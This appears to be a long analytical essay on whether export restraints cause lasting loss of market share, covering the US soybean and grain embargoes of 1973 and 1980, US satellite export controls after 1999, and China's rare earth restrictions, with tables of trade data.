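| Period | Brazil's soybean area, yearly average (million hectares) | Of which in the Center-West | Land opened by PRODECER by the end of the period |
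|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 3.7 | 0.2 | none |
| 1975–79 | 7.7 | 0.6 | first projects starting |
| 1980–84 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 1985–89 | 10.6 | 3.3 | less than 0.27 |
| 1990–94 | 10.6 | 3.7 | about 0.27 |
| 1995–99 | 12.4 | 4.6 | less than 0.35 |

Between the first two periods Brazil's soybean area doubled. About 86 per cent of the increase was in the south and southeast, far from most of the land that Japan would later help to develop. PRODECER was a small part of the later expansion in the Cerrado. According to JICA, the Cerrado's soybean area grew from 326,000 hectares in 1975 to 3.4 million in 1985, by which time the programme had completed only its first phase, of 60,000 hectares.

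Its defenders could fairly answer that hectares are the wrong measure for a pilot project, which is meant to show other people what can be done. Mizuho Research & Technologies, a Japanese consultancy, reports that many of the settlers fell deeply into debt and gave up farming, but that the projects attracted later farmers by showing that the Cerrado could produce reliable harvests. Ray thinks Brazil's expansion would have been slower without Japan's money.

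Even if all of PRODECER's 345,000 hectares came into use because of the embargo, and each hectare led farmers to clear ten more, that would account for about 9 million acres, or roughly a tenth of the 98 million that Brazil has added since 1977. This is a generous guess, since some of those farmers would surely have come anyway a few years later.

### Better soybeans and a new customer

The Cerrado was opened to soybeans mainly by research. Soybeans respond so strongly to day length that a given variety does best in a band usually no more than 250 kilometres wide, and the varieties Brazil had borrowed from temperate countries suited only its south. Embrapa, the national agricultural research agency founded in 1973, bred a soybean that thrives in the shorter summer days of the tropics. Brazilian scientists also found that several tons of lime per hectare would make the acid soil usable. The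 Center-West did not reach a tenth of Brazil's soybean area until 1978, but by about 1990 the regions outside the south had 41 per cent of it.

Japan helped pay for some of this research, so Embrapa's success was not wholly separate from the embargo. But Embrapa was a Brazilian agency, created for Brazil's own reasons. Hopewell (2016), in *The accidental agro-power*, rejects the idea that natural endowments made Brazil an agricultural power and argues that people constructed its comparative advantage. This is a good objection to the view that the land alone would have decided the outcome. But it gives the embargo theory little support, because most of the construction was Brazilian policy that began before 1973.

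Chinese demand, rather than Japanese, made Brazil the largest soybean exporter. China's soybean imports were negligible in the mid-1990s and four times Japan's by 2004. They reached a record 111.83 million tons in 2025, according to Dim Sums' *China's Soybean Imports Hit 111.83 MMT Record in CY2025* (2026). Brazil did not overtake the United States in soybean shipments until 2013, forty years after the embargo, and in 2024 it sent 73 per cent of its soybean exports to China. American farmers could not easily have met this demand on their own. Since 1977 Brazil has added more soybean land than the United States now has in total. American cropland is more or less fixed, so an Iowa farmer who wants to grow more soybeans usually has to grow less of something else.

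Japan, the country with the most reason to remember the 1973 embargo, still buys most of its soybeans from the United States. The Iowa Soybean Association puts the US share in 2024 at two-thirds, with 23 per cent from Brazil and 10 per cent from Canada. Those figures add up to about 100 per cent, but the association also says the US share has dropped below half since 2020, which contradicts them.

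If the two-thirds figure is right, the United States has lost about 23 percentage points of the Japanese market in fifty years. The embargo may have caused part of that loss. But the American share of world soybean exports is now only a little over a quarter. The United States has done much better in Japan, which the embargo alarmed, than in other markets, the opposite of what we would expect if broken trust had been the main cause of its decline. Japan buys about 0.7 million tons a year from Brazil, less than 1 per cent of Brazil's soybean exports.

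The United States did lose market share, but the soybean embargo probably caused little of the loss. It may have brought the opening of the Cerrado forward by a few years. Europe's oilseed subsidies could be a clearer case of damage, since European growers took sales directly from American ones, but the European Community also subsidised many other crops that nobody had embargoed.

### The grain embargo of 1980

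Seven years later the United States withheld grain from a single country, the Soviet Union, to punish it for invading Afghanistan. Washington had agreed in October 1979 that the Soviet Union could buy up to 25 million tons of American wheat and corn over the next twelve months. On 4 January 1980, after the invasion in late December, President Carter suspended all shipments above the 8 million tons a year guaranteed by an earlier agreement, which blocked 17 million tons.

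Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the missing grain. Argentina refused to promise. Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, used USDA estimates to work out what happened to Soviet grain imports in the first half of the year:

| Source of Soviet grain imports, January–June 1980 | Expected without the suspension (million tons) | Estimated actual imports | Change |
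|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3 | 3.1 | −12 |
| Other suppliers | 5.3 | 11.5 | +6 |
| Total | 20.6 | 14.6 | −6 |

Other suppliers filled half the gap within six months. The Soviet Union had to deal with many small sellers, pay more and put up with congested ports, but its total grain supply for the year, including its own harvest, was only about 3 per cent lower than it would have been without the embargo. By July the Canadians, Australians and Europeans were making new sales for the next season, and Argentina had signed a five-year supply agreement with Moscow.

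Despite the embargo, American corn exports in the first eight months of 1980 were nearly 6 per cent higher than a year earlier and wheat exports about 8 per cent higher, because countries that usually bought from Argentina and other exporters now bought from the United States. The price of corn in Chicago fell from $2.63 a bushel to $2.30 in a week but recovered to $2.68 by early February. Wheat in Kansas City fell from $4.40 to $4.01 and had also recovered by early February, but it fell to $3.78 in April and did not return to about $4.40 until September. President Reagan lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981, less than sixteen months after it began.

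Then American farming went into a deep crisis. Exports fell, farmers who had borrowed heavily in the 1970s could not repay, and many blamed the embargo.

### The USDA's study and its critics

*Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986), the USDA Economic Research Service's report on an inquiry ordered by Congress, examines the restrictions of the 1970s and 1980. It covers total trade, prices and farm income as well as sales to the embargoed country, and considers the embargoes alongside other changes in the world economy. The work it cites includes statistical models of world trade in feed grains and soybeans.

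The economists concluded that embargoes had not caused the farm crisis. The short restrictions of the 1970s had "little lasting effect on trade, prices, and farm income". The 1980 embargo had rearranged trade without reducing it much, and the government's payments to farmers had more than covered the immediate damage. They blamed the later decline in exports mainly on the strong dollar and weak world growth. A stronger dollar makes American wheat more expensive for an Egyptian or Brazilian buyer even if its dollar price stays the same. When families' incomes fall, they buy less meat, so farmers need less feed.

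In interviews with Agri-Pulse in 2018, two of the people behind the study stood by its main finding. John Lee, who had supervised it, said exporters could swap customers because one country's grain is much like another's. Alex McCalla, who led the team, thought the embargo had probably helped American farmers in the medium term because the government compensated them so well.

The study appeared only five years after the embargo ended, which is early for judging lasting effects. Zulauf, Coppess and colleagues (2018) revisited the question with nearly forty years of data in *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*. They agree that the embargo had little effect on export volumes at the time. But by 1983–84 the American share of world exports was lower for all three crops than before the embargo, and it kept falling. From 1980 the soybean share dropped by about 1.3 percentage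 points a year and the wheat share by 0.7. US wheat exports have never returned to their 1981 peak of 48 million tons. These declines persisted even though the dollar rose and fell several times and the world economy grew enormously, so Zulauf and colleagues ask whether the embargoes did more long-term harm than was recognized in the earlier study.

They are referring to lost reputation. The 1980 embargo was the fourth American restriction in seven years, after the 1973 soybean embargo and two moratoria on sales to the Soviet bloc in 1974 and 1975. The four together may well have done more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because an importer can attribute one interruption to bad luck but will start planning for the next after several. Bookins (1987) reports in *Carol Bookins on The Embargo Study* that the most common complaint about the study when it came out was that it neglected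 reputation. Nobody has a good measure of lost reputation, and Zulauf and colleagues themselves say that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to sort out the long-term damage.

### Price supports as a separate cause

Bookins, who ran an agricultural consultancy, thought the worst damage came from what Washington did to compensate its own farmers.

The main instrument was the loan rate, a fixed sum per bushel that the government lent farmers with their grain as security. If the market price stayed below the loan rate, a farmer could keep the money and give the government the grain. Few farmers would sell for less than that, so the loan rate set a floor under the American price. Because the United States was a large exporter, this floor held up the world price too. Farmers in other countries could sell just below it and be sure of finding buyers, while unsold American grain went into storage.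 Zulauf and colleagues call this an "umbrella" for the rest of the world.

According to Bookins, the embargo led the government to raise the wheat loan rate during 1980 from $2.35 a bushel to $3.20. Congress then used the higher rate as its starting point for the 1981 farm law, and the minimum rate for the 1982 crop was $3.55. Guaranteed income for wheat farmers also rose, and changes to the grain reserve encouraged them to store more grain. Carter had announced the embargo at the start of a presidential election year, which made farmers' losses an urgent political problem. The higher loan rates took effect as the dollar rose, so American grain became expensive just as the world economy slowed. Congress did not cut loan rates substantially until the 1985 farm law.

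The USDA's economists argued that Congress would have raised the rates anyway to keep up with inflation. Bookins questioned whether legislators starting from $2.35 would have raised the minimum by more than half in one law. They probably would not have, though they would have raised it somewhat. The embargo's share of the increase is the difference between the actual increase and the one Congress would have passed without the embargo, which nobody can observe.

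This argument is more convincing than the one about reputation because each step is visible: the embargo, the rise in the loan rate, the higher world price and the steady growth of foreign wheat exports after 1980. If Bookins is right, the embargo did contribute to a lasting loss of market share, but only through a policy that the government could have avoided. It could have paid farmers directly for their losses without supporting the world price. Any estimate of the harm done by a restraint has to include such domestic side effects, but they do not show that a rival was bound to take over.

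### Why the falling shares do not settle it

A country's export share can fall without it losing any customers. Suppose an exporter sells 70 units in a market of 100. If the market triples and the exporter, which has little spare land, raises its sales to only 100, its share drops from 70 per cent to 33. Something like this happened in soybeans, where world trade grew twelvefold in the forty years to 2004. Wheat is harder to explain this way because American wheat exports fell in absolute terms.

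The persistence of the loss is not evidence that the embargo caused it either. Zulauf and colleagues reason that if a strong dollar had been the cause, exports should have recovered when the dollar weakened. But Baldwin's beachhead argument was originally about exchange rates. A few years of an expensive dollar could have led farmers in Argentina or France to invest in land, storage and ports, which they would have kept using after the dollar fell. The price umbrella could have had the same effect. The embargo, the strong dollar and the price umbrella all came within about five years, and any one of them could have caused the lasting loss in the data.

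Juhász could isolate the effect of Napoleon's blockade because it protected some parts of France much more than others. The 1980 embargo doesn't allow as clean a comparison, but it did affect some crops more than others. Corn made up about 12 million of the blocked tons and wheat about 4 million, while soybeans were only a small part. If the embargo drove the decline, corn should have lost share fastest. But corn's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2000, more slowly than wheat's and far more slowly than that of soybeans, which had been declining since 1976. The fall in corn's share sped up after 2000, but that seems too late to be an effect of the embargo.

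This comparison is crude because a bad reputation might spread to every American crop, so Carter's corn embargo could have hurt soybeans too. Still, it fits the USDA's reading better than the critics'.

### The five questions

The two embargoes give different answers to the questions that help to show whether a restraint causes lasting displacement.

The two embargoes also differed in how long buyers could expect them to last. The 1973 controls dealt with a shortage, so buyers could expect them to end with the next harvest. A three-month gap was too short to justify clearing savannah for farmland, and Japan was investing to protect itself against future embargoes. Carter's embargo had no predictable end, since Soviet troops might stay in Afghanistan for years. Cochrane, writing in late 1980, was still weighing whether to continue it through 1981.

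In 1973 buyers had few alternatives to American soybeans, because the anchovy catch had collapsed and most of the world's soybeans came from the United States. The embargo therefore hurt buyers and gave other countries a strong reason to grow more soybeans. In 1980 the Soviet Union could buy grain from other suppliers, and the United States could sell to the customers those suppliers had left behind.

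*Sunk costs.* Clearing, liming and connecting the Cerrado was expensive, and a farmer who had done it was unlikely to stop growing soybeans because American ones were available again. But Brazilians bore most of the cost, over decades. The suppliers who replaced American grain in 1980 mainly redirected crops they already had. Cochrane warned that a long or total embargo would lead competitors, and Soviet farmers themselves, to expand their capacity, but Reagan ended the embargo before that warning was tested much.

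Brazil had plenty of cheap land and soon had soybean varieties suited to it, but its transport was very poor. In the early 2000s, moving a bushel to Europe cost $1.59 from western Mato Grosso, in the Center-West, compared with 84 cents from Iowa. Government subsidies, which began well before the 1973 embargo, helped Brazilian farmers overcome such obstacles. In grain, US loan rates gave foreign growers an advantage until Congress removed it.

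The American record gave importers little assurance that the United States would return as a reliable supplier. It restricted exports four times in seven years, though only the first restriction was aimed at customers in general. Importers therefore had good reason to want a second source. Japan helped pay for one but continued to buy most of its soybeans from the United States.

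## Controls that drive customers to other suppliers: US satellites after 1999

From 15 March 1999, the United States treated commercial satellites as weapons when licensing exports. It still sold them to almost everyone, whereas in 1973 and 1980 it had refused to sell. Buyers in allied countries, whom Congress had little wish to restrict, faced months of paperwork, and some ordered from European manufacturers instead.

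In 1995 and 1996 two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped work out why. A congressional inquiry concluded that they had passed on missile-related information without the necessary licences. Authority over satellite exports had moved in stages between 1992 and 1996 from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. In 1998 Congress, worried about China, voted to return that authority to the State Department, which applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). This was a unilateral restraint, because few other countries have ever controlled commercial satellites as arms, as Hoffner notes in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), a commentary for the Washington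 think tank CSIS.

### How a licence can lose a sale

Under ITAR, an American manufacturer needed approval to discuss technical performance with a customer, arrange insurance (usually in London), ship the satellite to a foreign launch site, and talk to the ground crew who would fly it. Chao (2009) told Congress in *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* that because the law classified the whole satellite as a munition, every component became one too, even a simple bolt.

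The rules also applied to American parts abroad, as US chip controls now do. A European company that put any American component in a satellite was subject to ITAR when it exported the satellite, and could not send it to China for launch.

The State Department and the satellite industry disagreed about how long licences took. In late 2000 the department put the average at 17 days for simple cases and 50 for those that other agencies had to review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls*. The industry's trade association said licences took 100 days, but a typical contract allowed only 90. Boeing's satellite business had increased its licensing staff from three people to twenty in two years.

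The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which drew on a government survey of 202 space companies, found that the State Department denied less than 1 per cent of export applications between 2003 and 2006. Yet the companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to ITAR over those four years, equal to about 17 per cent of what they sold abroad, mainly because of slow processing. The companies wanted looser rules and supplied the estimate themselves, so it may be too high.

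Some customers gave export controls as their reason for leaving American suppliers. Arabsat, a longstanding Lockheed Martin customer, ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared delivery delays, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. Telesat, a Canadian operator, also switched an order to Astrium. The head of US-based Intelsat said his company would pay slightly more to use a foreign manufacturer because it had trouble getting basic information from American ones.

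### Four measures of the loss

The best-known figures come from the trade association, which said that the American share of the world market had fallen from 75 to 45 per cent by late 2000. The Commerce Department's version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), is a fall from 63 to 41 per cent. The Air Force Research Laboratory also counted satellites launched:

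| What the share measures | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| World market, industry figures | 75% (average for the 1990s) | 45% (2000) | 30 points |
| Manufacturing revenue, including satellites for governments | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 22 points |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | 19 points |
| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | 10 points |

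The industry figures seem to reflect orders. In 1998 American manufacturers won 16 publicly reported orders for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and European manufacturers won 6. In 2000 the Americans won 13 and the Europeans 16. The American share of the two groups' orders therefore fell from 73 per cent to 45 per cent. The Americans won only three fewer orders in 2000 than in 1998, but they would have needed 21 to keep their share.

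Revenue responds much later, because the industry records it in the year of launch, two or three years after the order. Most satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were ordered before the new rules. But the American share of revenue in those years was already down to 52 per cent, so about half of the fall from 63 to 41 per cent happened before the rules could have had much effect. The revenue figures also include satellites that governments buy, usually from their own industries, so they depend on the Pentagon's budget as well as foreign customers' choices.

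The count of all communications satellites has a different problem. Its starting point includes the large fleets of small satellites that American companies built in the late 1990s for the telephone networks Iridium and Globalstar. Without them, the fall is 10 points, 6 of which had occurred by 1999–2001.

The loss of 30 points in under two years is the least representative of these figures because it compares a ten-year average with a single bad year. American manufacturers probably did lose orders immediately because of the rules, but over five years they seem to have lost closer to 10 points than 30 in the market where they competed for customers.

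### Alcatel's satellite without American parts

In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel took advantage of the controls by adopting a policy of building communications satellites without controlled American parts, which it could sell as "ITAR-free". The first went up on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. China was offering launches for up to 40 per cent less than its Western competitors, but only satellites with no American parts could use them.

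Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, and The Space Review calls the company the greatest beneficiary of American export policy. The new satellites cannot have contributed much to that rise, and they contributed nothing if the share counts launches or revenue, since the first of them flew in 2005. Alcatel could still have gained from customers who accepted American parts but did not want an American contractor, because fewer of their dealings with Alcatel would have needed a licence.

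Hoffner argues that the importance of ITAR-free satellites was largely a myth. Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, had abandoned the line by 2013. A State Department investigation found that the line's most profitable model had always contained American parts, because some American suppliers had neglected to get licences. Astrium never tried to compete in the ITAR-free market because it thought some American components were the best available. Its head of strategy described the market to Via Satellite as a niche.

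### Other explanations for the fall

The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported in 2001 that the State Department blamed the early losses partly on stronger competition and on technical faults in American satellites. European governments were also promoting their manufacturers, and the French state owned part of Alcatel.

Then the telecommunications boom ended. Three American companies were hit: Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its planned satellite fleet. A slump lowers the American share of sales only if it hurts American manufacturers more than others. This one probably did, since the failed networks were American. But the slump cannot explain the orders of 2000, because American and European manufacturers together won more orders that year than in 1998.

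Hoffner's most interesting objection is that American manufacturers had built up their 63 per cent share largely under ITAR. Many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 were ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department still controlled most exports. This raises the question of why the rules had not done the same damage earlier. A likely answer is that a slow licence loses a supplier few orders when its customers have nowhere else to go, and by 2000 they could go to Astrium or Alcatel. On this view, controls and competition together explain the damage, since each made the other more harmful.

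Young (2009), in *Record Testimony*, gave Congress what is probably the fairest account of what would have happened without the controls. He said that foreign space industries would have expanded eventually, but that American controls sped this up.

### "Permanently lost"

William Reinsch, who had run export licensing at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, said in 2011 that the industry had "permanently lost" market share. Congress authorised reform through the defence act for 2013, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing. If Reinsch was right, American manufacturers should have stayed well below their old share even after the change.

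Orders for commercial geostationary satellites are the best test, because manufacturers compete for them internationally and they respond quickly. Two editions of the Satellite Industry Association's annual report, the *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015) and the *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2021), give most of these figures:

| Year | Orders won by US manufacturers | All orders | US share |
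|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9 | 21 | 43% |
| 2012 | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| 2013 | 15 | 23 | 65% |
| 2014 | 12 | 21 | 57% |
| 2015 | 11 | 17 | 65% |
| 2020 | 12 | 23 | 52% |

The figures for 2015, the first full year after the reform, also appear in Reuters' *Satellite industry revenue tops $208 billion in 2015*.

Reinsch spoke in a bad year for American manufacturers. In the next two years, with satellites still under ITAR, they won about two-thirds of the orders, not far below their 73 per cent share in 1998. A rival that has already made its investments should keep its gains, so a recovery before the reform counts against the idea that the controls had locked in Europe's position. There were few orders, though, and in a year with 17, a single contract changes the share by about 6 percentage points.

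The reform itself had no obvious effect. Marco Caceres, an analyst at the Teal Group, had predicted in 2011 that dropping ITAR would not make "a radical difference". After 2015 the whole market shrank, and American manufacturers won only 4 orders in 2017, 4 in 2018 and 3 in 2019. They did better in 2020, but largely because a decision by the American telecommunications regulator led operators to order 13 satellites.

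Hoffner relies on revenue figures, in which the recovery looks stronger, with the American share reaching 69 per cent in 2013. But 75 per cent of American manufacturers' revenue in 2014 came from their own government, which was very unlikely to buy its spy satellites abroad. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how many foreign customers left or came back.

American manufacturers regained much of their lost market share, but apparently not all of it. Their share in 2020 was about 20 percentage points lower than in 1998, and nobody knows how much of that decline European competition would have caused without the controls.

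### Why the loss was only partial

Some features of the case should have made the loss permanent. Congress had written the controls into law, nobody knew when they would end, and three attempts to loosen them failed between 2000 and 2004. This uncertainty mattered more for satellites than it would for soybeans. An operator orders a satellite years before launch and then depends on it for about fifteen years, so customers had to guess what Congress would do over a long period.

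Customers could buy substitutes immediately, so the controls led to less new investment than one might expect. A satellite manufacturer needs test facilities that cost tens of millions of dollars. Astrium and Alcatel were in business before 1999, so they could take more orders without first deciding whether a new industry would be profitable.

The new sunk costs were mostly in components and in China. Astrium's parent company developed a satellite motor free of American controls, and China developed its own communications satellite, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. These investments are the most likely to outlast the rules, and market shares for finished satellites do not reflect the resulting losses to American suppliers. Chao thought the smaller component makers had suffered most because they had fewer resources for dealing with the licensing system.

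Neither European nor American manufacturers had a clear underlying advantage. The Europeans had state support, while the Americans had long experience and a very large customer at home, the US government. Cooper (2013), in *Written Testimony for Patricia A. Cooper*, told Congress that half of the satellites the main American manufacturers produced between 2001 and 2010 were for the military or civil government. That work kept factories and engineers busy while foreign orders were scarce. A government could not easily have supported soybean farmers in the same way.

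Customers had only modest reason to believe that the United States had returned permanently as a supplier. Authority over satellite exports had already changed hands twice in the 1990s, and the 2014 reform kept the ban on sending satellites or American components to China. The loss of Chinese customers does not yet count as lasting displacement, because that ban has never ended.

### Leading the market that came next

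While manufacturers competed for about twenty geostationary satellite orders a year, the industry moved to low orbit, where thousands of small satellites can provide faster internet connections than a few large ones much farther from Earth. American companies lead this new market by a wide margin, although they had fallen behind in some of the old ones.

The American share of the international commercial launch market fell from 40 per cent in 1996–2000 to 20 per cent in 2002–06, mainly because foreign rockets were cheaper, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2015 the American company SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket for the first time, and it has since reused many such stages. In 2025 American companies earned 59 per cent of the revenue from commercially procured launches, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive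 Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026).

SpaceX used its rockets to build Starlink, a satellite-internet network that made up around 60 per cent of all active satellites in 2025, according to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026). Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers by the end of September 2026. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* reports that SpaceX's connectivity business took in $5.25 billion in the third quarter. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than twice what the companies in the 2007 survey thought ITAR had cost them in four years.

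The United States has not won its old position back. American companies built 83 per cent of the commercially procured satellites launched in 2025 but earned only 47 per cent of manufacturing revenue, well below the 63 per cent they earned in 1996–98. They lead in launches, satellites operated and internet service, but these are different from selling expensive satellites to foreign operators.

The companies that lost orders after 1999 are not the main winners either. *Sovereignty and scale define opportunities in satellite constellation manufacturing* (Taylor, 2026) finds that independent manufacturers cannot compete for most of the work on new satellite fleets, because SpaceX and Amazon build their own. A country can therefore regain its lead without any recovery by the firms that lost business because of the restraint.

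SpaceX's business model probably also made the old controls matter less. ITAR slowed the sale of satellites to foreign operators, but SpaceX keeps its satellites and sells foreign customers an internet connection. This does not make the controls harmless, and there is no sign that they helped SpaceX. But the loss of foreign orders did not stop American companies from developing the next product, and SpaceX launched 833 Starlink satellites in 2020. European manufacturers kept some of their gains, winning 9 of the 23 geostationary orders that year.

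## Suppliers that are hard to replace: rare earths, chip chemicals and enriched uranium

Satellite buyers who disliked American licensing after 1999 could order from Europe the same year. Buyers of some other products can't switch that quickly, because a new supplier needs years to match the old one.

Three countries that were hard to replace as suppliers fared very differently after restricting sales. China restricted rare earth exports in 2010 and still dominates refining. Japan restricted exports of three chip chemicals in 2019, lost most of its sales of one and kept most of its market in another. The United States supplied enriched uranium to nearly everyone outside the communist world when it stopped taking orders in 1974. It shut the last of the plants that had produced that supply in 2013.

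### China's two restraints of 2010

Rare earths are 17 elements that manufacturers use in small amounts, especially in the strong magnets inside electric motors. They are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China had large deposits, cheap labour and lax environmental rules, and its share of world output rose from 27 per cent in 1990 to over 90 per cent by 2008, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025).

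Two separate restraints on China's rare earth exports began in 2010, and people often confuse them. In July China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, which affected every foreign buyer, citing illegal mining and pollution. In September shipments to Japan stopped after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near disputed islands. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Shipments resumed in late November, after about two months, according to *China restarts rare earth shipments to Japan* (Alabaster, 2010). China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

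World prices rose tenfold for some elements and 45-fold for others, peaking in 2011. The quotas probably caused most of the increase, since the cut-off was short and aimed at one country.

The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes studied the cut-off because it looked like a best case for economic sanctions. China had nearly all the supply, and Japan had large industries that needed it. They found that Japan adjusted before the embargo could do much harm. The quantities involved were so small that part of one smuggled cargo could meet a substantial fraction of normal demand, and Japanese manufacturers soon found ways to use less. Japan released the captain, but China made no progress in the dispute over the islands.

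### How far Japan diversified

The Japanese government set aside 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) to secure its rare earth supply, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023). In 2011 a state-backed agency and the trading house Sojitz began investing in Lynas, an Australian mining company. The agency also built up stockpiles, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). Subsidies encouraged recycling and designs that use less rare earth material.

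China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 85 per cent in 2009 to 58 per cent in 2020, according to METI, Japan's trade ministry. Japan's total demand for rare earths also fell, to 30 per cent below its 2010 level, according to the International Energy Agency analysis *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. If imports shrank in line with demand, Japan's purchases from China roughly halved.

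The fall then stopped. The share was already 58 per cent in 2018, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *Japan's new international resource strategy to secure rare metals*. For rare earth metals, excluding compounds, it rose from about 50 per cent in 2018 to 63 per cent in 2024, according to figures carried by TrendForce, a market research firm. *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* (Maekawa and Inajima, 2026) puts the share of all rare earth imports at around 76 per cent in January 2026, up 3.4 percentage points from a year earlier. A single month is weak evidence, and the three series measure different things, but none shows Japan still moving away from China.

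The new mines struggled once prices fell. Molycorp, which owned the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt. Lynas might have done the same in 2016 if its Japanese lenders had not restructured its loan, according to Quartz. A second restructuring in 2019 gave Japan priority supply until 2038. METI concedes in *経済安全保障政策* (2026), its slides on economic security policy, that some of the projects Japan backed became unprofitable after the cut-off ended.

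Molycorp could not compete once Chinese rare earth supply returned, and it closed. Lynas stayed open because a government was willing to pay for insurance against another interruption.

### What foreign manufacturers invented

Alfaro and colleagues estimated how much each manufacturing industry depended on rare earths, giving more weight to the elements that are hardest to replace, and compared industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry whose dependence was one standard deviation higher went on to hold 7.4 per cent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or doing without them. A South Korean company, for example, redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare earth magnet and cited the rise in rare earth prices in its patent application. Hanlon found the same response among British inventors when American cotton ran short.

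More surprisingly, the exposed industries' exports also grew faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure, which adds up to nearly 3 per cent over eight years. The effect was strongest in Europe and Japan. China's exposed industries showed no such gain, although they had plenty of rare earths.

Electric cars and wind turbines use rare earths and were growing anyway, but a lasting boom in them would not explain why the surge in patents faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015. The study also controls for subsidies, foreign demand and each industry's general rate of patenting. Its results show that exposed industries outgrew others, but they don't show that the restriction left foreign economies better off. In the study's model of world trade, China gains modestly and slight losses fall on other countries, which would have lost heavily if companies had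 been unable to innovate.

China therefore lost some demand for its rare earths and some of the advantage it might have given its own manufacturers. Whether it also lost its place as a supplier is a separate question.

### How China kept refining

| Stage | China's share around 2005–2010 | China's share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 98% (2009) | 60% |
| Separation and refining | close to 100% (about 2010) | 91% |
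| Sintered permanent magnets | about 50% (2005) | 94% |

The early figures for mining and refining come from Alfaro and colleagues and from METI's slides, and the rest from the IEA. The later mining and refining figures cover only the elements used in magnets, so the comparison is rough. Even so, China's share of mining fell substantially, its share of refining fell only a little, and its share of magnets nearly doubled.

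Ore from a new mine is of little use without somewhere to process it, and some Australian and American ore has gone to China for separation. The IEA estimates that refineries for critical minerals cost between 20 and 150 per cent more to build outside the dominant country and around 50 per cent more to run. Skills and equipment are also scarce. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for one important step in making high-performance magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

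The restrictions may even have helped China's magnet industry. According to METI's slides, Japanese companies may have moved later stages of production abroad because they could not get enough rare earths at home. This seems to conflict with the export gains that Alfaro and colleagues found, but both could be true, since a Japanese motor manufacturer can thrive while using magnets from China. It is hard to tell how much China's magnet industry would have grown without the restrictions, given the country's low costs and enormous market for electric cars.

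In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of the heavier rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut or paused production. Officials then granted licences and exports recovered, but by spring 2026 dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths that help magnets withstand heat, cost around five times as much in Europe as in China. Much broader controls followed in October 2025, covering foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths. China suspended these a month later and has extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April controls remain in force.

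After Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke in November 2025 about defending Taiwan, China targeted Japan a second time by tightening controls on exports of goods with military uses. By June 2026 it had shipped no dysprosium or terbium metal to Japan that year, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium material in the first half of the year, 82 per cent less than before the controls, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) reported in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* that corporate filings in July suggested shortages were starting to affect the wider economy.

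Other supplies held up better. Japan could still get light rare earths, which China does not control, and China's magnet exports to Japan in August were 17 per cent lower than a year before, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Japan had spent fifteen years diversifying its suppliers, but had concentrated on the light elements that Lynas mainly produces, and it still depended on China for all of its heavy ones. In March 2026 Lynas agreed to reserve 75 per cent of its heavy rare earth oxide for Japan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Gholz and Hughes were right about the two-month cut-off in 2010, but the current one, which is longer and narrower, seems to be doing more damage.

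Customers could easily afford to do more. Rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the price of a car by 0.1 per cent. But the manufacturers of magnets and motors would bear most of the extra cost at first, and any that paid it would have to compete with others that bought from China.

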